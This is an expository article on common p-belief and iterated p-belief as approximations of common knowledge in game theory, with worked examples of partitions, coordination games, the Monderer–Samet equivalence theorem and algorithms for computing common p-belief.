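# Common p-belief and iterated p-belief: approximate common knowledge and the events on which people can act together

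## States, information and common knowledge

Common p-belief is a concept in epistemology and game theory that describes how close a group comes to common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A group has common p-belief in something when each member thinks it at least p likely to be true, each thinks it at least p likely that all the members think so, and so on without end. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced the concept in 1989 as a weaker substitute for common knowledge. Iterated p-belief is a closely related concept built from separate chains such as "Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes". Both concepts matter for joint action because someone who gains from joining in only if the others join has to consider what the others believe, including what they believe about everyone else.

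Everyone in a group can know a fact without the group having common knowledge of it. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, illustrates this with a classroom game due to the philosopher Daniel Greco. Each student writes down the name of a US state without talking to the others. If they all write the same one, and it is not the state they are in, each gets $10. If the professor first tells the whole room that she grew up in Maine, "Maine" becomes the obvious answer. If she instead whispers it to each student, adding that she is telling nobody else, every student still knows where she grew up but has no reason to expect the others to write "Maine".

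### States, events and partitions

Game theorists describe uncertainty with a state space Ω, the set of all ways things could be. One state, ω, is the actual one. An event is any subset of Ω, and it holds at the states it contains. "E and F" is the intersection E ∩ F, and "E implies F" means E ⊆ F.

An umpire draws one of four letters, W, X, Y or Z, each with probability 1/4. The letter drawn is the state. He privately tells Ann whether it is one of W and X or one of Y and Z, and privately tells Bob only whether it is Z. A person's information partition divides the state space into cells of states that the person cannot tell apart. Ann's partition is {W, X}, {Y, Z}, and Bob's is {W, X, Y}, {Z}. If the letter is W, Bob knows only that the state is in {W, X, Y}. The notation Qᵢ(ω) means the cell of person i's partition that contains the state ω, with Ann as person 1 and Bob as person 2.

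Ann does not know what the umpire told Bob, but she knows what he would have told Bob at each letter. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) contains a four-state example with these same two partitions, and it assumes that everyone knows everyone's partition. Aumann argued that this assumption loses no generality, because a full description of a state includes how each person gets information in it. If Ann were unsure what Bob had been listening for, we would split the states further.

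Beliefs come from a common prior, a single probability distribution P over the states. Each person conditions it on their own cell, using P(E|F) = P(E ∩ F)/P(F). At W, Bob's probability that the letter is in the first pair is (2/4)/(3/4) = 2/3, while Ann's is 1. They differ only because they have different information. The economist John Harsanyi defended the common prior as a general rule, arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, since some people respect each other's opinions and still disagree heartily. In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) finds that his results on games do not depend on the common prior, whereas those on agreement and trade do.

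If an event is a union of a person's cells, that person can always tell whether it holds. {Y, Z} is such an event for Ann, and {W, X, Y} is one for Bob. Morris calls an intersection of such events, one per person, a simple event. The intersection of these two is {Y}, so {Y} is simple, although neither Ann nor Bob can ever know that the letter is Y. Simple events matter because people can act only on their own information. When Ann and Bob each decide on that basis whether to join a venture, the states at which both join form a simple event.

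### Knowledge and common knowledge

A person knows an event when it holds at every state the person cannot rule out:

KᵢE = {ω : Qᵢ(ω) ⊆ E}.

The operator Kᵢ turns one event into another, so it can be applied again to its own output. K₂K₁E is the event that Bob knows that Ann knows E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) lists the laws of this kind of knowledge. Whatever a person knows is true. If a person knows something, they know that they know it, and if they don't know it, they know that they don't. A person knows "E and F" exactly when they know E and know F, so Kᵢ(E ∩ F) = KᵢE ∩ KᵢF. Much of what follows uses this conjunction law.

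"Everyone knows E" is the event K∗E = K₁E ∩ K₂E. Let E be the event {W, X, Y}, "the letter is not Z". Ann knows E at W and X, and Bob knows it at W, X and Y, so K∗E = {W, X}. Suppose the letter is W. Both know that it is not Z, and Ann knows that Bob knows. But Bob does not know that Ann knows, because he cannot rule out Y, where Ann would have heard "second pair" and been unable to exclude Z.

Common knowledge of E is what remains after an endless series of such demands:

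CK E = K∗E ∩ K∗K∗E ∩ K∗K∗K∗E ∩ …

In the letters example, no state satisfies both of the first two demands. We can also write the list as separate chains: Ann knows E, Ann knows that Bob knows E, Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows E, and so on, with the same for Bob. The two versions are equivalent by the conjunction law, since knowing that both people know E is the same as knowing that Ann does and knowing that Bob does. The law fails for belief with a probability below 1, which is why common p-belief and iterated p-belief differ.

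The usual credit for the endless list goes to the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) set out to explain how customs such as languages hold together. Lewis did not actually begin with the list. As Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, sets out the definition, a group has common knowledge of a fact if some state of affairs A holds, such as a public announcement, and three conditions are met:

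1. Everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
2. A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
3. A indicates to everyone the fact in question.

The first and third conditions give each person a reason to believe the fact. If people also have reason to think that they share background information and standards of inference, each can work out that A gives the others the same reason, then that the others can work this out too, and so on. Vromen points out that Lewis never properly proved the step that carries the inference from one person to the next, and Vromen's restatement of the argument takes that step as an axiom. The chain consists of reasons to believe, which nobody has to think through. Lewis later regretted the name "common knowledge", because what people come to believe in this way may be false.

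Greco's example suggests that the list must be endless. The professor can whisper to each student that she is telling everyone about Maine, but that only this student knows she is telling everyone. Everyone then knows that everyone knows, yet the fact still does not seem to be out in the open. A longer whisper adds a third level of knowledge with the same result, and the method appears to work for any finite number of levels. Lederman thinks the argument can be resisted, because the whispers soon become so tangled that students might not follow them, or might doubt that their classmates had, and would then lack even the finite level of knowledge the story assigns them. He is less impressed by the complaint that finite minds cannot hold infinitely many beliefs, since he believes, for every number n above zero, that no one has ever seen Santa Claus exactly n times.

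Aumann found a way to check for common knowledge without going through the list. One state is reachable from another if a series of steps connects them, where each step stays within a single cell of Ann's partition or of Bob's. An event is common knowledge if it contains every state reachable from the actual one. For example, Bob's cell at W also contains Y, and Ann's cell at Y also contains Z. So Z is reachable from W, and "not Z" is not common knowledge at W. The sets of mutually reachable states form a partition of their own, called the meet of the individual partitions. It is the finest partition that doesn't split anyone's cell.

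The same test has a form that extends more easily to probabilities. An event F is self-evident if everyone knows it whenever it holds, that is, if F ⊆ K∗F. The self-evident events are the empty event, the cells of the meet and the unions of those cells. E is common knowledge at ω exactly when some self-evident event F contains ω and lies inside E. If F is self-evident and lies inside E, then everyone knows E throughout F, so F ⊆ K∗E. Since everyone also knows F throughout F, everyone there knows that everyone knows E, and the argument repeats for every level. Conversely, suppose every item on the endless list holds. Each person then knows every item and so, by the conjunction law, knows them all together. CK E is therefore self-evident, and it lies inside E because knowledge is always true.

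Suppose the umpire also announces in front of both Ann and Bob whether the letter is Z. Ann's partition becomes {W, X}, {Y}, {Z}, and Bob's does not change. The event {W, X, Y} is now self-evident. If the letter is W, Ann and Bob each already knew that it was not Z, but the announcement makes this common knowledge.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden consider Lewis's and Aumann's accounts of common knowledge irreconcilable, because a model made of states and cells leaves out Lewis's relation, in which one thing indicates another to somebody. The work on p-belief builds on Aumann's model.

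### The coordination game

Two people each choose action 0 or action 1, without seeing what the other does. Each person's payoff depends on both choices:

| | The other plays 0 | The other plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Play 0 | a | b |
| Play 1 | c | d |

Morris assumes that a > c and d > b, so each person wants to match the other. A best response is an action that gives the highest expected payoff, given what a person believes the other will do. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will play 1 with probability x. Playing 1 brings her xd + (1−x)c on average, and playing 0 brings xb + (1−x)a. The first is at least as large when x(d−b) ≥ (1−x)(a−c), which is to say when x is at least

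q = (a−c) / ((a−c) + (d−b)).

This is the confidence threshold. The numerator, a−c, is how much a player loses by playing 1 instead of 0 against someone who plays 0, and d−b is how much the player gains by playing 1 instead of 0 against someone who plays 1. The best response depends on the payoffs only through these two differences. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses a version in which two generals decide whether to attack. Each general gets 1 from a joint attack, loses M by taking part in a failed attack, and gets 0 by staying put. Then a = b = 0, c = −M and d = 1, which gives q = M/(M+1). If M = 9, a general needs to be 90% sure that the other will attack.

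An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. When the payoffs in the table always apply, "both play 0" and "both play 1" are equilibria. When people have private information, a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each of a person's cells, and in equilibrium the rule must be a best response at every cell.

Iterated deletion of dominated strategies is a weaker requirement than equilibrium. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the other person does. The procedure deletes all such strategies, then deletes any that are strictly dominated in the game that remains, and repeats this until none are left to delete. Every equilibrium strategy survives.

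Suppose that in the four-letter example the umpire again only whispers, and that Ann and Bob have the generals' payoffs, with Z as the state in which an attack always fails. Let M = 3, so that q = 3/4. If Bob hears "Z", attacking loses 3 for certain. If Ann hears "second pair", Z has probability 1/2 for her, so attacking brings her at most (1 − 3)/2 = −1. The first round of elimination removes both of these attacks. If Bob hears "not Z", he gives probability 2/3 to W or X, the only states where Ann might still attack. This is below 3/4, so the second round removes his attack too. Bob therefore never attacks, and neither does Ann when she hears "first pair", even though at W both know that a joint attack would succeed.

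If the loss from failure is reduced to M = 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.6. The first round of deletion is the same as before, but deletion then stops because Bob's belief of 2/3 is now above the threshold. There is an equilibrium in which Ann attacks when she hears "first pair" and Bob attacks when he hears "not Z". With the umpire's public announcement, attacking at W, X and Y is an equilibrium however large M is.

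### Why an approximation is wanted

Morris and Shin observe that a statement true at every state is automatically common knowledge among people who reason correctly and share the same state space. Facts that people learn from evidence are harder to make common knowledge, because even good evidence is seldom conclusive, and each person has to allow that it may have misled the others or never reached them. If messages can get lost, for instance, no number of confirmations makes the content of the first message common knowledge.

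Even a fact in plain view may not be common knowledge. In a case that Lederman published in 2018, and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Alice and Bob look at a toy sailboat whose mast is 300 cm tall. Eyesight is approximate, so for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob knew, it would look 298 cm tall to Alice. The steps continue down to 100 cm, as Aumann's walk led from W to Z, so by this argument Alice and Bob lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Lederman concluded that people never have common knowledge of anything. Daniel Immerman replied in 2021 that the chain often breaks because people know of gaps in the range. If Alice and Bob knew that thieves had taken every mast between 100 and 300 cm, the chain could not start. His reply preserves common knowledge in some cases, but makes it depend on what people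 happen to be able to rule out.

People do coordinate without common knowledge, and the example of the letters suggests how. When the letter is W and M is 1.5, Ann and Bob attack together in equilibrium, although it is not common knowledge that the attack can succeed. Bob does not know that Ann knows it can, but he gives a probability of 2/3 to her knowing, and he needs only 0.6 to attack.

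## Believing an event with probability at least p

A belief of 0.99 would lead Bob to attack just as his belief of 2/3 does, since both are above his threshold. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, worked with an operator that records only whether a person's probability for an event reaches a chosen level p. Person i p-believes E at the state ω if E has a conditional probability of at least p given i's cell, so

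Bᵢᵖ E = {ω : P(E | Qᵢ(ω)) ≥ p}.

Here p is above 0 and at most 1. Every cell must have positive probability, since otherwise the conditional probability would be 0 divided by 0.

An example from Morris illustrates the operator. An umpire rolls a fair die. He privately tells Ann which of the sets {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6} contains the result. He tells Bob only whether it is in {1, 3, 4} or {2, 5, 6}. Let E = {1, 2, 3} be the event that the result is at most 3, and let p be 0.6. Ann can always tell whether E holds, so B₁ᵖE = {1, 2, 3}. Bob gives E a probability of 2/3 when the result is in {1, 3, 4} and 1/3 when it is in {2, 5, 6}, so B₂ᵖE = {1, 3, 4}.

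The operator's output is an event, so the operator also applies to beliefs about beliefs. Bob 0.6-believes E when the result lies in {1, 3, 4}. If Ann hears "1 or 2", she assigns this event probability 1/2, so she does not 0.6-believe it. If she hears "3" or "4", she is certain of it. Hence B₁ᵖB₂ᵖE = {3, 4}. When the result is 4, Ann knows that E is false and also knows that Bob 0.6-believes it.

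### How the operator behaves

If E implies F, anyone who p-believes E also p-believes F, because F is at least as probable as E in every cell. If r is at least p, anyone who r-believes E also p-believes it, so raising p can only remove states from the event that someone p-believes E. In the example, Bob 0.6-believes E at three states and 0.7-believes it at none.

People are certain of their own p-beliefs. Bob gives E the same probability throughout each of his cells, so B₂ᵖE is a union of his cells, and he can always tell whether he is in it. When he p-believes E, he gives probability 1 to the event that he does, and when he does not, he gives probability 1 to the event that he doesn't. Fukuda (2019), in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets*, finds that certainty about not p-believing depends on beliefs being additive, meaning that the probabilities of mutually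 exclusive events add up. A person who reasons only from statements of the form "I believe this with probability at least so much" can rule out any state at which she would give some event a lower probability than she does now. If her beliefs are additive, this leaves only states at which her beliefs are exactly the same, because giving more probability to one event means giving less to its complement. Without additivity, other states may remain, and she may fail to p-believe something without being certain that she fails to.

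In *Quantified Beliefs and Believed Quantities*, Samet compares the assumption that a person is certain of his own beliefs with a weaker axiom, which requires only that his estimate of his own estimate be correct. Under the weaker axiom, he may not be certain of his own beliefs, but he is certain that he is certain of them.

Certainty about one's own information also gives a formula for simple events. If E₁ ∩ E₂ is a simple event, with E₁ as Ann's part and E₂ as Bob's, then

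B₁ᵖ(E₁ ∩ E₂) = E₁ ∩ B₁ᵖE₂,

and likewise for Bob. In a cell inside E₁, the joint event is exactly as probable as E₂, and in a cell outside E₁ its probability is 0. If E₁ and E₂ are the events that Ann attacks and that Bob attacks, the formula means that Ann p-believes in a joint attack exactly when she is attacking and p-believes that Bob is. In the lecture notes *Review on Common Beliefs*, Oyama (2018) builds this formula into the definition of the operator, and works with each person's possible private signals, called types, in place of cells.

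Suppose that in an infinite sequence of events F₁ ⊇ F₂ ⊇ F₃ ⊇ …, each event implies the one before. A person who p-believes every event in the sequence also p-believes their intersection, the event that all of them hold. This is because, within a cell, the probabilities of F₁, F₂, F₃, … converge to the probability of the intersection, and if they are all at least p, so is their limit. Proofs about common p-belief need a step of this kind because common p-belief imposes infinitely many conditions.

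The step fails if belief requires a probability of more than p. Suppose a lamp has an even chance of lasting forever. If it doesn't, it fails on day 1 with probability 1/2, on day 2 with probability 1/4, on day 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Someone with no further information gives "the lamp still works after day n" a probability of 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is more than 1/2 for every n. But the intersection of these events, "the lamp never fails", has a probability of exactly 1/2. If belief requires a probability of more than 1/2, this person believes every event in the sequence but not their intersection. If it requires at least 1/2, the person believes the intersection too.

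Under the "at least p" definition, a person can p-believe the limit of a growing sequence of events without p-believing any event in the sequence. For example, suppose the probability that the lamp has failed by day n is below 1/2 for every n, while the probability that it fails at some time is exactly 1/2. A person can then ½-believe that the lamp will fail without ½-believing that it will fail by any particular day. Requiring a probability of "more than p" would avoid this, but the endless list of demands in common p-belief is a shrinking sequence, for which "at least p" is the better choice.

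### False beliefs and the lottery

Unlike knowledge, a p-belief can be false. When the die shows 4, Bob 0.6-believes that the result is at most 3. The common prior limits how often this happens. Across the states where a person p-believes E, the probability of E is at least p, because it is an average of E's probabilities in the cells that make up those states, and each of those is at least p. Bob's belief is right in two of the three states where he holds it. If p is 1/2 or lower, a person can p-believe both an event and its opposite, as with the two sides of a fair coin.

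A larger difference from knowledge is that a person can p-believe each of several events without p-believing that they all occur. Suppose a lottery has ten tickets, each equally likely to be the single winner. Each ticket loses with probability 0.9, so a person with no inside information 0.9-believes that ticket 1 loses, that ticket 2 loses, and so on. But the probability that all ten lose is 0. Anyone who p-believes "E and F" still p-believes each of them, but the converse fails whenever p is below 1, as a lottery with enough tickets shows.

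Philosophers meet the same difficulty in the "Lockean" account of belief, on which a person believes a proposition if and only if its probability exceeds some threshold. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) keeps the requirement that a believed proposition be sufficiently probable, but drops the claim that every sufficiently probable proposition is believed. In its model, a person's evidence determines a set of states, and the person believes whatever is true in all of them. Anyone who believed of each ticket that it loses would then also believe that they all lose. Since that has probability 0, it can't be believed, so the person must lack the belief about at least one ticket, even though that ticket is as likely to lose as the rest. The threshold operator suits the study of coordination whether or not it captures the ordinary meaning of "believe", because whether Bob should attack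 depends on whether his probability that Ann attacks reaches q.

The damage from combining beliefs has a limit. Suppose that at some state a person p-believes each of K events F₁, …, F_K. Each event then fails with a probability of at most 1−p, given the person's information. The probability that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of these K probabilities, so it is at most K(1−p). The probability that none fails is therefore at least 1−K(1−p), which gives

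Bᵢᵖ F₁ ∩ … ∩ Bᵢᵖ F_K ⊆ Bᵢ^(1−K(1−p)) (F₁ ∩ … ∩ F_K).

Morris uses this bound to compare different kinds of approximate common knowledge. No better bound holds in general, because the lottery attains it. Tickets 1 to 5 all lose with probability 1/2, which is 1 − 5 × 0.1, and for all ten tickets the bound is 0. The lottery is the worst case because no two tickets can both win, so no two of the ten beliefs can be false together. If the ten events were independent, all would hold with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

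If a person believes each of K events with probability at least p, they believe that all K occur with probability at least 1 − K(1−p). To guarantee that this probability is at least r, p must be at least 1 − (1−r)/K, which is 0.99 for ten events and r = 0.9. For any p below 1, the bound 1 − K(1−p) falls to 0 or lower once K reaches 1/(1−p), so no such p is high enough for every K. This matters because hierarchies of beliefs about beliefs have no last level, so the number of events to be believed has no limit.

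### Probability 1 and knowledge

A person who gives probability 1 to each of a sequence of events also 1-believes that they all hold. Each event fails with probability 0, and a countable sum of zeros is 0, so the probability that at least one fails is 0.

Even so, 1-belief need not be knowledge. Fukuda gives the example of a number drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1. The rational numbers in the interval form a countable set with total length zero, so a person believes with probability 1 that the number will be irrational. But the person does not know this, because their information does not rule out a rational number.

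The same thing can happen with a die if we add a seventh state, with probability 0, in which the die comes to rest on a corner. Suppose the umpire tells Ann the same thing in this state as when the result is 1 or 2. When she hears this message, Ann 1-believes that the result is at most 3, but she doesn't know it, because her cell contains the corner state. If the die is on a corner, her 1-belief is false. Morris notes that, on a countable state space, 1-beliefs are always true exactly when every state has positive probability. In that case an event has probability 1 in a cell only if it contains the whole cell, so 1-belief and knowledge are the same. Knowledge always implies 1-belief, since whatever a person knows has probability 1.

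Mistaken 1-beliefs have probability 0 in total, which is why economists often ignore the difference. Fukuda reaches this result without assuming that people's information forms a partition. In Fukuda's model, a person has a prior and, at each state, a probability distribution and a set of states she considers possible. The prior must equal the average of these distributions. She must also believe, in a yes-or-no sense, that her probabilities are what they are, and must give probability 1 to anything she believes in that sense. These conditions imply that the sets of possible states form a partition, except perhaps on a set of states with probability 0, and that her probabilities come from conditioning the prior on that partition.

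If the state space is also countable and every state has positive probability, yes-or-no belief is the same as knowledge, and common belief of this kind is the same as common knowledge. A theorist therefore cannot use such a model to study players who have a common belief that everyone is rational but might be wrong.

### Signals that vary continuously

The definition of Bᵢᵖ requires each cell to have positive probability, so there can be only countably many cells. Many natural examples don't meet this requirement. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris 1997) discusses one in which Ann observes a number x₁, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and Bob observes a number x₂, which is uniform within a distance ε of x₁. (The two ends of the interval are joined, so that no number is special.) Any particular value of x₁ has probability 0.

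Suppose that after seeing x₁, Ann treats x₂ as uniform between x₁ − ε and x₁ + ε. The probability she gives to an event about x₂ is then the share of that interval on which the event holds. Let ε be 0.1, and let E be the event that x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Ann 0.75-believes E if at least three quarters of her interval, a length of 0.15, falls between 0.3 and 0.6, which happens when x₁ is between 0.35 and 0.55. In general, if an event is that x₂ lies in a range of length at least 2ε, the values of x₁ at which Ann p-believes it form the same range with each end moved in by ε(2p−1). This range is smaller than the original whenever p is above 1/2.

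Probability theory also allows other assignments, however. With continuous signals, a conditional probability of E given Ann's information is any function f that depends only on what she observes and whose integral over A equals P(E ∩ A) for every event A whose occurrence she can always determine. Changing f at a single value of x₁ alters none of these integrals. We could therefore set Ann's probability of E to 1 when she sees exactly 0.9, even though x₂ is then far from the range, and the new function would be just as correct. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether Ann p-believes E at a particular state.

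Kajii and Morris remove the ambiguity by treating events as equivalent if they differ only by a set of probability 0. Their operator acts on classes of equivalent events. To apply it to the class of E, they take every permissible conditional probability f and form the set of states where f is at least p. Any two permissible functions agree except on a set of probability 0, so the resulting sets are all equivalent and make up exactly one class. In the example, this class contains the event that x₁ lies between 0.35 and 0.55, with or without its endpoints, and the same event with the single value 0.9 added.

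Intersections and unions of classes work as they do for ordinary events, provided that they involve only countably many classes, because uncountably many sets of probability 0 can together fill the whole space. Kajii and Morris prove that the new operator keeps the properties of the old one. It is monotone, and the formula for simple events still holds. If a person can always tell whether a class holds, the operator leaves that class unchanged. It also preserves the intersections of decreasing sequences. If each Fₙ₊₁ implies Fₙ, the conditional probabilities of the Fₙ decrease to that of their intersection except on a set of probability 0, and the earlier argument about limits applies everywhere else.

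Under this approach, we can ask whether someone p-believes an event at a single state only if that state has positive probability. Otherwise, we can ask only whether they p-believe it throughout some larger event, ignoring sets of probability 0. Kajii and Morris find this approach more elegant, but for many applications they recommend fixing one natural conditional probability for each person, such as the uniform beliefs in the example. The operator then applies to ordinary events at ordinary states, and their theorem on common p-belief holds at almost every state, whichever permissible version of the conditional probability we fix.

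## Common p-belief and its two definitions

We can weaken common knowledge by stopping after a finite number of levels, or by keeping every level and requiring something weaker than knowledge at each. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, calls the first "almost-common" knowledge and the second common "almost-knowledge". Common p-belief is of the second kind, with p-belief replacing knowledge at every level.

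Mutual p-belief is the event that everyone p-believes E. For Ann and Bob it is B∗ᵖE = B₁ᵖE ∩ B₂ᵖE, and in a larger group the intersection runs over all the members. Common p-belief of E is the event

CᵖE = B∗ᵖE ∩ B∗ᵖB∗ᵖE ∩ B∗ᵖB∗ᵖB∗ᵖE ∩ …

We can name the levels of this list L₁, L₂, L₃, …, where L₁ = B∗ᵖE and Lₙ₊₁ = B∗ᵖLₙ. On this iterative definition, E is common p-belief at a state if the state lies in every level.

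Monderer and Samet started from a definition that avoids the list. An event F is p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it holds, that is, if F ⊆ B∗ᵖF. On their fixed-point definition, E is common p-belief at ω if there is a p-evident event F such that

ω ∈ F ⊆ B∗ᵖE.

Suppose a loudspeaker truthfully announces that a train is cancelled, and Ann and Bob each independently have a 95% chance of hearing it. Let F be the event that both hear it. When F holds, Ann knows that she heard the announcement and assigns probability 0.95 to Bob having heard it, and the same is true of Bob. So F is 0.95-evident. When F holds, both also know that the train is cancelled. The cancellation is therefore common 0.95-belief whenever both hear the announcement, and we can show this without working out what Ann believes about Bob's beliefs about her beliefs.

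Burrell and Schoenebeck (2020), in *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks*, consider the list the more natural definition and evident events the more convenient one. They add that evident events are closer to how people might reason, since it is unrealistic to expect anyone to consider an infinite hierarchy of beliefs.

Aumann's test for common knowledge requires the self-evident event to lie inside E, whereas the fixed-point definition only requires F to lie inside B∗ᵖE, because people can p-believe E at states where it is false.

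### Why the two definitions agree

Monderer and Samet proved that the two definitions give the same set of states. One direction needs only monotonicity, the rule that anyone who p-believes an event also p-believes whatever it implies. Suppose F is p-evident and F ⊆ B∗ᵖE = L₁. By monotonicity, B∗ᵖF ⊆ B∗ᵖL₁ = L₂. Because F is p-evident, F ⊆ B∗ᵖF, so F ⊆ L₂. Repeating this step shows that F lies in every Lₙ, and therefore F ⊆ CᵖE.

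For the other direction, we need a suitable p-evident event at every state where the whole list holds. We use CᵖE itself. It lies inside L₁ by construction, so we only need to show that it is p-evident, which takes two steps.

1. The levels shrink. L₁ implies that Ann p-believes E. If Ann p-believes L₁, then by monotonicity she p-believes that she p-believes E. She is never wrong about her own p-beliefs, so she does p-believe E. The same argument applies to Bob, so L₂ ⊆ L₁. Applying B∗ᵖ to both sides gives L₃ ⊆ L₂, then L₄ ⊆ L₃, and so on.
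2. At any state in CᵖE, everyone p-believes L₁, because the state is in L₂. Everyone p-believes L₂, because the state is in L₃, and likewise for every level. The previous section showed that a person who p-believes every event in a shrinking sequence also p-believes their intersection. This is the continuity property, and the intersection here is CᵖE. So everyone p-believes CᵖE whenever it holds.

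The corresponding proof for common knowledge uses the conjunction law where this one uses continuity. The conjunction law fails for p-beliefs, but this proof does not need it, because each level implies the one before, so the levels' probabilities of failing do not add up.

Continuity is needed only to connect evident events with the list. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, start from the fixed-point definition and show without continuity that CᵖE is p-evident. If E is common p-belief at ω, some p-evident event F contains ω and lies inside B∗ᵖE. Every state in F also meets the definition, so F ⊆ CᵖE. Since F is p-evident, everyone at ω gives F, and therefore CᵖE, a probability of at least p. Fukuda (2021), in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model Itself?*, also defines common belief through evident events, and requires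 only that belief operators be monotone.

If everyone p-believes CᵖE, then everyone p-believes every level, so every level holds. Together with the second step above, this gives B∗ᵖCᵖE = CᵖE, so E is common p-belief exactly when everyone p-believes that it is. One person's belief is not enough, since Ann can p-believe that E is common p-belief when it isn't.

### The largest p-evident event

If F and G are p-evident, so is their union. At a state in F, everyone gives F a probability of at least p, and therefore gives F ∪ G at least that probability. The same reasoning applies at a state in G, and it extends to any number of events. Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, use this argument to show that there is a largest p-evident event inside B∗ᵖE, which is the union of all such events. By the equivalence theorem, this union is CᵖE.

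Unlike their union, the intersection of two p-evident events may not be p-evident. In Morris's example of the die, Ann learns which of {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6} contains the result, and Bob learns which of {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6} does. The events {1, 3} and {1, 4} are both 0.5-evident, because at every state in each event, Ann gives that event a probability of 1/2 or 1 and Bob gives it 2/3. But their intersection, {1}, is not 0.5-evident, because Bob gives it a probability of only 1/3. Self-evident events, by contrast, are closed under intersection as well as union.

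The union argument also requires the same people to hold the beliefs in both events, or at least enough people to hold them at every state. Burrell and Schoenebeck relax common p-belief so that only a given fraction of a population has to hold the beliefs. The union of two evident events is still evident if that fraction can consist of different people at different states. But their definition of an evident event requires one fixed group for the whole event, so the union may not be evident. For example, if half of a two-person population must hold the beliefs, Ann could hold them throughout one event and Bob throughout the other, with neither holding them throughout the union.

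As Krafft and colleagues point out, nobody gives a p-evident event F a probability strictly between 0 and p. If Ann's cell contains any state of F, she p-believes F at that state, and her probability for F is the same everywhere in the cell, so she p-believes F throughout it. Since CᵖE is p-evident, each person's probability that E is common p-belief is either 0 or at least p.

### Computing common p-belief

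On a finite state space, the proof also gives a procedure for computing CᵖE. The procedure starts with L₁, the states at which everyone p-believes E. Each round deletes every state at which somebody gives the remaining set a probability below p, and the set left when no more states can be deleted is CᵖE. The order of deletion doesn't matter, because no state of CᵖE is ever deleted. Everyone at such a state gives CᵖE a probability of at least p, and the remaining set always contains CᵖE. Each round deletes at least one state or ends the procedure, so n states need at most n rounds of deletion. Testing every event separately would take 2ⁿ tests, which is 64 for a die and more than a billion for 30 states.

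In the die example, let E be the event that the result is at most 3. We now compute the common p-belief of E at two nearby values of p.

| Level | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | {1, 3} | {1, 3} |
| L₂ | {1, 3} | {3} |
| L₃ | {1, 3} | empty |

At both values of p, Ann p-believes E at 1, 2 and 3, and Bob p-believes it at 1, 3 and 4, so L₁ is {1, 3}. When the result is 1, Ann has heard "1 or 2" and gives {1, 3} a probability of 1/2, which is just enough for p = 0.5. When the result is 3, she is certain of {1, 3}. Bob gives it 2/3 at either state, so the procedure stops and C^0.5 E = {1, 3}.

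For p = 0.6, Ann's probability of 1/2 is too low, so state 1 is removed. That leaves {3}, to which Bob gives only 1/3, so state 3 is removed too. E is therefore not common 0.6-belief in any state. Yet when the result is 3, E is true, Ann is certain of it, Bob gives it probability 2/3, and each of them 0.6-believes that both 0.6-believe it. The first failure is at the third level. Bob cannot rule out a 1, and if the result were 1, Ann would think 2 equally likely. If the result were 2, Bob would doubt E.

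Krafft and colleagues designed an algorithm that finds CᵖE for all values of p in one run. For a given set of states, it finds the lowest probability that anyone, at any state in the set, gives either to the set or to E. It deletes the states where this minimum occurs, continues until every remaining probability exceeds it, and then calculates the new minimum. For the die, the whole space has a minimum of 0, because Ann gives E no chance at 4, 5 or 6. Deleting these states leaves {1, 2, 3} with a minimum of 1/3, which is Bob's probability for E at 2. Deleting 2 leaves {1, 3} with a minimum of 1/2, and the next deletions leave nothing. So CᵖE is {1, 2, 3} for p up to 1/3, {1, 3} for p above 1/3 and up to 1/2, and empty for any higher p. Krafft and colleagues prove that every finite state space yields a nested sequence of this kind.

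They used the algorithm to model choices in a coordination experiment that Thomas and colleagues published in 2014. In the model, a player attempts the joint action with a probability equal to the largest p at which she p-believes that there is common p-belief that the action can pay off. The model fit people's decisions better than three alternatives, two of which limit players to a fixed number of levels of reasoning. This result is some evidence that people respond to degrees of common p-belief, but it does not show that they carry out the calculation.

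### Common knowledge as a limiting case

If every state has positive probability, 1-belief is the same as knowledge, so B∗¹ and K∗ are the same operator and C¹E is the event that E is common knowledge. If some states have probability 0, common knowledge still implies common 1-belief, but the converse can fail. In an example from Liang, state 1 has probability 0. One person cannot tell it from state 2, while the other can tell all the states apart. At state 2, the event {2} is common 1-belief but not common knowledge.

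In *Common Knowledge with Probability 1*, Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) remove the mismatch by adding to each person's information the events to which that person assigns probability 0 or 1.

Common p-belief approaches common 1-belief smoothly as p rises, as long as the state space and everyone's information stay the same:

C¹E is the intersection of CᵖE over all p below 1.

Any 1-evident event is also p-evident, and 1-believing E implies p-believing it, so C¹E lies inside every CᵖE. For the converse, let F be the intersection of the events CᵖE over all p below 1. At a state in F, each person gives both CᵖE and E a probability of at least p for every such p, and so gives E probability 1. The events CᵖE shrink to F as p rises to 1, so by continuity each person also gives F probability 1. F is therefore a 1-evident event on which everyone 1-believes E, so it lies inside C¹E.

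On a finite space, common p-belief coincides with common knowledge before p reaches 1. In the die example, no one assigns any event a probability strictly between 2/3 and 1. So for any p above 2/3, p-belief is certainty, and common p-belief is common knowledge.

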